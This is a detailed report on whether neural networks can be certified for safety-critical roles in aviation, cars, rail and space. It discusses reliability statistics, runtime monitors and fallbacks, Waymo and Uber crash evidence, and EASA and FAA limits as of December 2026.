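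Developers usually choose a network because it does some task, such as finding a landing pad in poor light, better than conventional software. A conventional backup may therefore be worse at that task. If the backup is equally good, developers have less reason to use a network, except to save memory or computing power.

### The pilot as fallback

A pilot can often do things a simple backup can't, such as choosing a field to land in. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot that keeps learning in flight and has two layers of backup. A trusted recovery function intervenes first, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

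But a pilot has to recognise the problem before acting. In the dive example, the aircraft loses another 250 metres of height if the pilot reacts in three seconds instead of half a second. Boeing also assumed a three-second reaction for the 737 MAX, and Indonesian investigators found its assumptions about the pilots' response wrong. In the X-62A's closest passes, a safety pilot might have had about one second to react. The reaction time that designers assume in a safety assessment is useful only if ordinary crews can meet it when they are surprised or busy.

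ASTM's standard lets a human serve as the recovery function, which must be trusted and available when needed. In its ground-collision example, however, the pilot is the untrusted function, because pilots can become disoriented or lose consciousness. Both views are reasonable, since a pilot is a good backup for slow problems that are easy to see but a poor one for sudden failures or those that also affect the pilot. A monitor could warn the pilot early, but it would first have to detect the network's mistake.

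### Where the single point goes

The network is not a single point of failure if its wrong outputs can cause an accident only when something else also fails. A controller that orders a dive can meet this test if independent sensors detect the dive and a working backup has enough height to recover. A broken monitor would not cause an accident by itself, because the network would also have to make a dangerous mistake. Someone still has to test the monitor regularly, as with any standby.

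If the monitor cannot detect a certain mistake, the network remains a single point of failure for that mistake. For example, if an aircraft's camera system misses a lorry and the monitor can check only that system's output, the aircraft can hit the lorry even if the monitor has no fault.

A monitor that can take control can also cause an accident by itself. MCAS, a conventional safety function, pushed the nose of a sound aircraft down because one sensor was wrong. A ground-collision monitor could pull an aircraft up into traffic. The switch is another possible single point of failure, since every command passes through it and the aircraft may lose control if the switch stops passing them on. Engineers can duplicate the monitor and switch and develop them to level A, which they already know how to do for simple software.

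Shared sensors are harder to deal with. If a false altitude reaches the network, the monitor and the backup, all three may place a descending aircraft at a safe height. A second altimeter of a different kind would help, as would a second source for the runway's position. For a vision system, though, that second source has to work when the camera doesn't and be accurate enough to reveal the network's errors.

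## Can testing or service experience show that a network is reliable enough?

If developers could measure a network's failure rate, they could enter it in a fault tree, as they do with a pump's. A rate below one failure in a billion hours would also make a monitor much less important. Developers could try to measure the rate by testing the network or by counting its failures in service.

### Three billion hours

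If a network fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*n*). That chance is about 5 percent when λ = 3/*n*. After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Experience without a failure | Hours | 95% upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft for a year | 3,000 | 10⁻³ |
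| 1,000 aircraft for a year | 3 million | 10⁻⁶ |
| The same fleet for 30 years | 90 million | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Enough for the catastrophic limit | 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ |

One machine would take more than 340,000 years to accumulate three billion hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Test conditions must also resemble those of future flights, someone must notice every failure, and the network must stay unchanged.

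This argument is older than the use of networks in aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a conventional system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. The expected time to the first failure is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the record of one program, whose failure probability per input fell below 0.1 percent as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that testers tend to find the frequent bugs first and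 leave the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that someone with no prior opinion of a program, after seeing it run for *t* hours without failure, should give it an even chance of surviving another *t* hours. Giving it an even chance of surviving a billion more hours would therefore require observing a billion hours without failure.

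Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Whether testing is practical depends largely on how often the software has to respond to an input. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a month needs 16 days of testing, while a system with ten inputs a second needs over a million years. A network that steers from video belongs to the second category.

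### How conventional software got around the limit

The A320's software went into service without three billion hours of testing. *Design for Validation* reports that Brian Perry, head of avionics at the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, admitted that the authority could not fully verify it. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Certifiers instead accept evidence about the development process.

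Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still thought this an inadequate substitute, but they also pointed out that process evidence can support the claim that a program may have no errors left, because reviews and proofs aim to remove every error. A program with no errors never causes a failure, however briefly it has been tested. This argument is plausible for a small, proved program such as the one on Paris Metro Line 14.

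Developers cannot argue that a vision network is perfect, because they usually know that it is sometimes wrong. An image classifier that is right 99.9 percent of the time may be an excellent product, but its developers still have to show that the remaining mistakes are rare enough or harmless enough, which requires measuring a failure rate. The exceptions are networks small enough to check exhaustively, such as those in a Safety Net.

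Networks also lack conventional software's long record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a development method that has succeeded on all *n* of its past projects. Someone with no prior opinion should put the chance of success on the next project at

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

By Laplace's rule of succession, ten successes in ten past projects give a 92 percent chance that the next will succeed, while no past projects give 50 percent. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume that the projects are alike. Aviation has decades of experience with level A programs but none with level A vision networks. Engineers also gain confidence by changing a trusted design a little at a time, which is harder with a network because retraining may alter any output.

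### Errors per image and failures per hour

Tests of vision networks usually give an error rate per image, while the aviation target is per hour. At ten images a second, a camera takes 36,000 an hour. If every wrong image caused a failure, the network could be wrong on at most

10⁻⁹ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴

of its images. A network that is right 99.99 percent of the time would be wrong 3.6 times an hour.

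Counting each of those errors as a failure would greatly overstate the danger, because a single wrong position usually does no harm if a correct one follows a tenth of a second later. Suppose the aircraft is in danger only when the network is wrong on ten images in a row. If the errors were independent, the probability of this for any given ten images would be (10⁻⁴)¹⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is negligible.

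But consecutive images show almost the same scene. Suppose that after one wrong image, the next is also wrong with probability 0.9. The network is still right 99.99 percent of the time, but its errors now come in runs, at a rate of 0.36 runs an hour. Of those runs, 39 percent last at least ten images, which would put the aircraft in danger about once every seven hours.

Treating images as independent also exaggerates the evidence from a test. A thousand one-minute landings produce 600,000 images. If the network gets them all right, the 3/*n* rule seems to show that it is wrong on fewer than 5 images in a million. But its errors may depend on conditions that last for a whole landing, such as low sun on a wet runway. The test then contains only 1,000 independent trials, and shows only that the network fails on fewer than 3 landings in 1,000. A rate per flight can be more useful here, and Littlewood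 and Strigini suggest one for flight control because failures are most likely during take-off and landing.

### What the training data can guarantee

Generalisation bounds from learning theory limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The simplest version counts the networks that training could have produced. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of images has a chance of at most e^(−ε*N*) of classifying *N* independent images correctly. Multiplying this by the number of possible networks gives an upper limit on the chance that any network this bad would classify all *N* correctly.

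The runway alignment network has about 2,300 weights. If each takes 32 bits, there are 2⁷³·⁶⁰⁰ possible networks (2 to the power 73,600). For 95 percent confidence with its 179,327 training images, the bound is

ε = (73,600 × ln 2 + ln 20) / 179,327 ≈ 0.28.

Even if the network had stayed within the permitted error on every training image, this would guarantee only that it exceeds that error on less than 28 percent of new images.

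A separate test set gives a much better guarantee, because nobody used it to choose the weights. If the network made no errors on its 26,396 test images, the 3/*n* rule would give a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ errors per image, which still allows errors on about four images an hour.

In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used training data to obtain tighter bounds on error. Their bounds were 16 to 22 percent for networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, while the networks' error on test images was about 3 percent. Many earlier bounds for such networks exceeded 100 percent and were therefore uninformative. But all these calculations assume that the images are independent and that new ones come from the same source as the old. Successive video frames are not independent, and repainting a runway may make new images differ from the old ones.

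In a 2020 report, specialists from EASA and Daedalean claimed to have found a way to determine a network's failure rates in a safety-critical aviation application, a landing aid that finds the runway in camera images. Fenn and colleagues object that the report withheld a material explanation of the method from the public, and they knew of no broadly accepted technique for determining such rates. The method may be sound, but outsiders cannot check it, so the claim is weak evidence that other developers could do the same.

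### Simulation and rare events

Modern computers could run the test that Butler and Finelli thought impossible. Three billion hours of video at ten images a second is about 10¹⁴ images. If one processor handles 1,000 images a second, 10,000 processors would process them all in about four months.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers make very long tests feasible. The main doubts are then about the test itself, such as whether the software that judges each answer is correct. For a vision network, engineers also have to show that the simulated images resemble real ones. Runway detectors trained on one simulator's images did poorly on images from other simulators, so a test without failures in one simulator may be weak evidence that a detector will be reliable at a real airport.

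Simulation results are much more convincing when a system does badly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware in simulation and on a track. It had only 6 of the 14 behavioural competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. A modest test can establish a crash rate that high if the simulated traffic is reasonably realistic.

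Engineers can also test dangerous situations more often than they occur, then adjust the measured failure rate to match how often they do occur. Suppose one landing in 10,000 combines low sun with a wet runway, and the network fails on one in 100 of those landings and never on others. Ordinary testing would produce one failure in a million landings. Testing only the difficult landings would produce one in 100, and dividing that rate by 10,000 would give the true rate.

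In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a method of this kind made tests of automated driving 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The gain depends on knowing how often each situation occurs and roughly where the failures are. In the landing example, if the network also failed on dry runways at noon, the faster test would miss those failures.

### Starting from earlier evidence

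A test without failures adds to the confidence engineers already had reason to hold. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that a network fails once in a billion hours, and think that it otherwise fails once in 100,000 hours. If the network runs for 300,000 hours without failing, their confidence rises to 99.4 percent, because the worse network would have had only a 5 percent chance of passing. If the alternative is one failure in ten million hours, the same test raises their confidence to only 90.3 percent.

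Most of the confidence in the billion-hour figure therefore comes from the initial belief. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), an engineer wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only 1,000. The engineer must already believe roughly the million-hour figure before the test begins.

Insurers have a similar problem when a driverless fleet moves to a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) examines how much weight to give a fleet's earlier record once its operating conditions change. An aircraft developer who used miles driven on streets as evidence of safety on a runway would also have to justify the weight given to them, and those two tasks have much less in common than driving in two cities.

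### What driverless cars have shown

Cars provide the most operating experience with neural networks in a safety-critical job. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
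|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals were calculated from those counts with standard methods and do not include uncertainty about the human drivers.

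Human drivers do not report many of their crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for this, but not the figures for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, so those two comparisons may understate its cars' advantage. It also adjusts for where its cars drive within each city, but cannot adjust for the time of day.

Independent researchers found a smaller but still large difference. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) read the reports of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent over nearly 50 million miles. With about 64 Waymo crashes, the 95 percent interval for the reduction would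 be roughly 60 to 76 percent.

The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports its president's conclusion that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that the advantage did not appear in Texas. By June 2026, after 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo was reporting 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

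A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re also found that, across 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. It had 90 percent fewer than human drivers in recent cars with modern safety features.

### Which questions the mileage can settle

These studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. The evidence on serious injuries is also good, although it rests on only three Waymo crashes.

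Proving that driverless cars have a lower rate of deaths than human-driven cars would take hundreds of millions of miles more than the 7.14 million in an early study of Waymo's cars, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). By the 3/*n* rule, if human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show with 95 percent confidence that it did better. Waymo had not driven that far by June 2026, and its cars have already been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. A national average for human drivers would also be a poor comparison for Waymo, because it includes motorways and country roads.

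The mileage is even weaker evidence about the aviation target. At an average of 15 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 18 million hours. Three crashes with a serious injury or death in that time give a rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 170 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The comparison is rough, since the other driver may have caused some of the crashes. But even 18 million hours with no such crash would not have shown that the rate was below 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

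Waymo's record also covers the whole system, which combines networks with conventional software, maps, several types of sensor and help from remote staff, so it cannot show how often the networks were wrong. Waymo has changed the software repeatedly over several years, so no single version has driven all those miles. The record does not cover other companies, and Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo because its competitors publish little or no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that reports crashes to the US regulator, but without mileage it can compare only the types of crash.

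### The Uber crash in Tempe

Investigators can sometimes learn more from one crash than from millions of miles of driving. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Uber's test cars had driven only a few million miles by then. One death in three million miles is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 0.8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles, so the count alone could not show that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

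US investigators found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not recognise that she was crossing the road. It identified the emergency with about 1.2 seconds left. A rule meant to prevent needless braking then delayed its response by a second.

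The changing classifications of the pedestrian probably came from a learned component, but engineers had written the rules that discarded her path and delayed braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's computer was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and investigators named the failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They criticised Uber's safety procedures and its poor supervision of its drivers. A better network, a different rule or an attentive driver might each have prevented the crash.

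### Recalls and stoppages

Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle, and both cars wrongly predicted how it would move. Waymo later recalled the software in 444 cars.

In May 2025 it recalled about 1,200 more after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also recalled its software that month after a crash in Las Vegas. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites both recalls. The table separates the likely causes as far as public accounts allow.

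| Case | What happened | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | A car hit a pedestrian whom another driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her while pulling over | Wrong classification of the impact, followed by a programmed response |
| Waymo, December 2023 | Two cars hit the same towed truck | Motion prediction, a task that developers often give to networks |
| Waymo, recall of May 2025 | Cars hit gates and chains | Not clear from public accounts |
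| Zoox, April 2025 | A robotaxi wrongly predicted another car's movement, and the two collided | Motion prediction |
| Waymo, autumn 2025 | Cars passed stopped school buses | Software, but the public record does not identify the component |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Cars stopped in San Francisco during a power cut | Operations: too many requests for remote help at once |

Cruise recalled 950 cars and stopped its driverless service nationwide. Waymo's school-bus recall covered about 3,000 cars. Waymo had already updated the software, but the Austin school district reported more violations after the update. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers need a long period without failures before they can trust a fix.

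The disruption to Waymo's service during the San Francisco power cut could have happened without an error by any network. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that some cars waited in the road for a reply, and Waymo suspended the service.

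## What may a learned component do today?

Nobody can yet show that a neural network is reliable enough for a function whose failure would be catastrophic, so aviation regulators limit networks to functions where failure would do less harm. In Europe, the failure can be classed as major at worst, two classes below catastrophic. In the United States, the FAA has accepted a way to approve one network whose failure would be minor. Road authorities are much more permissive and let Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

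Few of these limits are laws about AI. Most come from guidance, draft standards and agreements with individual companies.

### Europe's two limits

The clearest limits are in a concept paper on machine learning that EASA published in 2024. The paper describes what the agency is likely to expect from manufacturers. It is not law, and EASA does not regard it as definitive guidance, but the agency can apply it to individual projects in the meantime.

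For supervised learning, EASA will at first accept a learned constituent only if it contains no items at level A or B. A constituent is one or more networks plus the conventional software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. For unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data, EASA will accept only level D.

EASA also forbids developers to reduce the assurance level of items inside a constituent. In conventional designs, a level A monitor may allow the complicated function it watches to drop to level C. Without that reduction, a network that helps perform a function whose failure would be catastrophic stays at level A, and EASA does not accept networks at that level. The table shows the combined effect.

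| Worst failure of the function | Level of the function | Lowest usual level for a part behind an independent monitor | Level for a network under EASA's paper | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | C | A | No |
| Hazardous | B | D | B | No |
| Major | C | D | C | Yes |
| Minor | D | D | D | Yes |

EASA's rule refers to items "within" a constituent, so a manufacturer might argue that the whole constituent could get a lower level because a conventional monitor outside it shares the work. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, read the rule more strictly, as giving a network no credit for being only one part of a larger system.

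If developers cannot fully explain the network or meet all the objectives for its training, EASA expects them to reduce the remaining risk, for example by monitoring the network's output and switching to a conventional backup. EASA does not allow them to use the monitor to excuse gaps in the safety assessment.

EASA says it is cautious because there is little operating experience with the guidance, and because some methods for meeting the guidance's objectives at the highest levels do not exist yet. It plans to revisit the limits as experience grows.

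### Who is in charge

EASA also sorts systems into AI levels by how much authority each system has. These levels are separate from assurance levels. The table applies the AI levels to a system that helps steer an aircraft along a runway.

| AI level | Division of authority | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | The human decides and acts | A display shows the pilot where the centre line is |
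| 2: teaming | The system may decide and act, but the human oversees it and can override it | The system steers while the pilot watches |
| 3A: advanced automation, safeguarded | The system decides and acts, and a human monitors it remotely | The system steers while someone on the ground supervises |
| 3B: advanced automation, unsupervised | The system decides and acts alone | The system steers an aircraft with no supervisor |

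The 2024 paper covers only AI levels 1 and 2. A pilotless air taxi that relied on a network to find its landing pad would fall outside the guidance both because it would be at AI level 3 and because the network's failure could be catastrophic. The pilotless version of the level A runway study described earlier has the same problem.

A function with a low AI level can still be unsafe. A display that only assists the pilot would be level A if the pilot could not notice a fatal error on it, as with the false guidance in the Smart Eye example.

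### Learning assurance

For the functions it accepts, EASA asks for learning assurance, which is planned work to show with enough confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The developer must also show that the learned component meets its requirements, works on new data and tolerates disturbances.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests coming up the right. Learning assurance adds another V for the network, which makes a W. For the runway system, the work would go roughly as follows:

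1. Engineers write requirements for the constituent and define its operational design domain, such as the runway widths, lighting and camera positions it must handle.
2. They collect and label images that cover this domain, and divide them into sets for training the network, for choosing between candidate networks and for the final test.
3. They train the network, measure its errors on images it has never seen, estimate how much worse it could do in service, and test it with disturbed images.
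4. They convert the trained network for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
5. They test the converted network on that computer, then in the constituent, and finally in the complete system.

The first three steps mostly belong to the added V. In the last two, the network becomes a fixed program, and developers can use the existing standards for software and hardware. They must also keep records that link each version of the network to its data and training run. These records can help investigators find out whether a bad answer came from missing images, wrong labels or a faulty conversion.

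Steps 1 and 3 are much harder than they look. Step 3 requires a numerical limit on errors with new data, and the simplest such limit for the small runway network was 28 percent. For Step 1, Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into a domain for the network. For instance, a rule that the aircraft lands only when visibility is above 800 metres does not specify how much contrast the training images need.

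After approval, EASA expects companies to record data in service, look for signs of declining performance and correct any problems they find. If a correction involves retraining, they may have to repeat much of the testing.

### What EASA has proposed since

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The rules cover AI levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposal sets general requirements for any technology instead of amending the rules for each part of aviation.

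A second proposal is supposed to adapt these requirements to particular parts of aviation. EASA intends to amend the rules for air taxis, among others. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September.

In June 2026 EASA also released a draft of its next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds AI level 3, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. The announcement does not mention any change to the limits on assurance levels. Comments closed on 12 August, and in early December EASA still listed the paper as a proposal. Issue 02, from 2024, is therefore still the latest finished version, and manufacturers have to plan for its limits.

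The EU's AI Act is already law, but it affects aircraft, like cars and trains, only indirectly. For aircraft, Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements include data governance, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. EASA is using NPA 2025-07 to bring them into aviation (EASA, 2026). The Act contains no failure rates and no single-failure rule, so it does not settle whether a network may perform a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

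### One network at a time in the United States

The FAA started from individual projects instead of general guidance. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety contains principles but no detailed certification rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several of them:

- Developers should use the existing safety process unless it is clearly inadequate.
- The first approvals should be for networks that no longer learn in service, unlike the one on NASA's F-15.
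- AI should start in less critical functions, and in lower-risk aircraft such as experimental ones, before moving to others.
- People should not treat AI as if it were a person, because its designers and developers remain accountable for what it does.

When existing guidance doesn't fit a project, the FAA and the applicant can agree on another way to show that the design complies with the rules and record it in an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power.

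Collins gave the FAA a description of the altitude network and the conditions it is meant for, an account of its data and training, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that allows this kind of evidence for the network. The network was at level D, and although it was only a small part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax the requirements.

This shows that the FAA can accept a trained network under its existing rules, but it is weak evidence that the same method would work at level A. If the network recommends a poor altitude, the aircraft will probably just burn more fuel. The pilot can ignore the advice, and usually needs a controller's permission to change altitude. The conventional algorithm also gives engineers something to compare the network with, which they would not have for a network that recognises runways.

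### The missing standard

Software developers in the United States and Europe can follow DO-178C, but learned components have no equivalent standard. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on one since 2019. It will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

SAE International and EUROCAE have not yet published the standard ARP6983 / ED-324. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026, according to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December.

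The first edition will not permit a network to perform a function whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous either. Developers may not use it above level C, and it covers only supervised learning done before the network enters service. Human factors and information security are outside its scope. The committee plans a later edition for other techniques, and a report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

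The FAA also has a deeper objection, which Bezzecchi and colleagues report. It thinks the draft concentrates on how people develop a network and pays too little attention to the finished product. It expects developers to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained network and prove that it meets them:

| Characteristic | Question for the altitude network |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely does it match the right answers in its data? |
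| Behaviour | What does it recommend inside and outside its intended conditions? |
| Expected error | How far off is it likely to be on a new flight? |
| Confidence | How strong is the statistical evidence for that figure? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the recommendation change if the aircraft's weight is slightly wrong? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover every combination of inputs it should accept? |

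Critics have long complained that DO-178C judges the process more than the product. For networks, the FAA now makes a similar complaint, with good reason: a careful team can follow every step of the W-shaped development process and still train a network that fails at night. But the statistical characteristics are also the hardest to establish at very low failure rates, so relying on them does not remove the obstacle to level A.

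### The traffic detector that was due in 2025

The most ambitious civil project close to approval has been a Daedalean system that finds other aircraft in camera images. It aimed for level C, two levels above the minimum and one above the Collins network. Missing an aircraft is serious, but the system supplements the pilots' own lookout, which they must still keep.

In a sponsored article, AIN (2025) reported that the FAA and EASA had finished two of their four audits and that Daedalean expected approval by the end of 2025. Neither regulator appears to have announced an approval by early December 2026. *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (Aerospace Testing International, 2026) reported the sale in January. According to AOPA, Destinus planned to use the technology in unmanned aircraft, which may have changed the project's priorities.

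Daedalean has also worked on landing guidance and on finding an aircraft's position without satellites, according to Vertical. Errors in those functions could be catastrophic, so approval of the traffic detector would not carry over to them.

### Cars

Carmakers can follow ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, which extends the standards for malfunctions and insufficiencies to AI in road vehicles. It covers the whole life of an AI system, from requirements and data to monitoring on the road. It has no equivalent to EASA's ban on the two highest levels. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO must replace or withdraw within six years.

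SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes methods for testing AI-based parts but sets no mandatory requirements. The law has more influence over who may operate a driverless car. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and states can add conditions for driving without a human. California requires a permit, and the car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition when something fails, such as by stopping at the roadside.

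Waymo's driverless cars use networks for work that could kill someone, which EASA's limits would rule out in an aircraft.

### Trains

Driverless metros such as Paris Line 14 do not need learned obstacle detection because platform doors and closed tracks keep people away from the trains. An ordinary railway has level crossings, fallen trees and trespassers. Drivers now watch for these hazards, so a driverless train would need another way to detect them.

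Long stopping distances make this difficult. A train travelling at 160 kilometres per hour and braking at 0.9 metres per second squared needs about 1,100 metres to stop. At that distance, a person half a metre wide is three or four pixels wide in a camera image that is 4,000 pixels across and covers 30 degrees. The network has to recognise the person from those few pixels, without mistaking bushes for people and stopping the train unnecessarily.

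Israel Railways has bought a system from Rail Vision that uses cameras and learned image recognition to warn drivers about obstacles. If the system misses an obstacle, the driver is no worse off than without it, as long as the driver keeps watching. In Germany, the Siemens-led research project safe.trAIn worked on how to argue that a driverless regional train with learned obstacle detection would be safe, but the project did not authorize such trains to run.

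A general standard on AI and functional safety, ISO 22440, is also in draft, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Railways could draw on the standard, but it would not replace their own approval rules. For now, the conventional signalling system decides whether a section of track is clear of other trains, and a learned detector can be added without taking over that job.

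### Spacecraft

ECSS published a handbook on machine learning for space systems in 2024. Like all ECSS handbooks, it gives non-binding advice, so a project must still satisfy the usual rules on failures and software categories. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) covers a wider range of uses, including guidance and control, but it comes from a research project and has no regulatory force either.

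The easiest uses are ones that cannot endanger the spacecraft. ESA's PhiSat-1, launched in 2020, carried a neural network that identified cloudy pictures so that the satellite did not waste time sending them to Earth. An error could lose a good picture or send a useless one, but could not turn the satellite away from the Sun.

A network that steered a crewed capsule would face a much stricter test, because NASA's rule on the failure of every copy of a program would apply to it whether or not the rule mentions networks.

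### Are aviation's limits too strict?

The best argument for the limits is that mistakes at levels C and D are survivable, so engineers can put networks on aircraft, see how they fail and improve the methods before anyone's life depends on a single output. EASA also doesn't have to decide, project by project, whether an untested argument is good enough for level A.

However, experience at lower levels will provide less evidence about the higher ones than this suggests. Suppose 1,000 light aircraft each fly 100 hours a year with a learned traffic detector. By the 3/*n* rule, three years without a dangerous failure would support the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for major conditions. Supporting the limit for hazardous conditions would take 300 years, and supporting the limit for catastrophic conditions would take 30,000. Many failures would also go unnoticed, because an aircraft the detector misses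 usually passes at a safe distance.

Delay can also lead to deaths. *Sunny Swift* (2026), a safety publication from FOCA, the Swiss aviation authority, reports an average of six fatal mid-air collisions and 13 resulting deaths a year in EASA's member states. Almost all of this risk is in general aviation, which includes most private flying. Suppose a learned detector would prevent a third of those deaths if every aircraft carried it, and the benefit were proportional to the share of aircraft equipped. If half the fleet carried it, each year of delay would mean about two more deaths. The true figure could be much lower, because pilots have other ways to detect nearby aircraft. Radio equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position needs no neural network, but it does not help with aircraft that don't carry it.

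A detector can be worth having even if it often fails. Suppose a pilot sees 60 percent of approaching aircraft and a detector independently finds 90 percent. Together they find 96 percent. If the pilot relies on the detector and sees only 20 percent, they still find 92 percent. But if the detector finds only half the aircraft and the pilot's share drops to 10 percent, together they find 55 percent, less than the 60 percent the pilot originally saw alone. The benefit of early approval therefore depends on how pilots change their behaviour as well as on the network.

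Manufacturers also worry that Europe and the United States will require different evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that companies would then have to do much of the work twice, and that the extra cost could keep useful systems off the market. The group's employers would benefit from a common process, but the concern is reasonable, especially for small companies that make equipment for light aircraft.

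Pilots' unions, including the Air Line Pilots Association in the United States and the European Cockpit Association, want automation to support an airliner's two pilots, not replace either of them. They argue that people can deal with situations no designer foresaw. Some developers promise to respect this. Ryan reports that Kairós, which makes an AI system that helps crews compare options, says "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

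A pilot's authority is little help against a sudden error, such as wrong steering just after touchdown. EASA told Asian and Pacific regulators that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asked whether people can realistically do what is expected of them when things go wrong.

The ban on levels A and B is easy to justify for vision networks that nothing else can check, but a blanket ban on level reductions is harder to justify. A proven limiter may justify some reduction in a controller's level, whereas a monitor that cannot detect a missed obstacle does not justify one for a vision network. A rule that distinguished between these cases would allow more useful systems without relying on ineffective monitors, but certifiers would have to judge each monitor individually.

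### Permitted roles and required fallbacks

| Industry | What a learned component may do in December 2026 | Basis | Required fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
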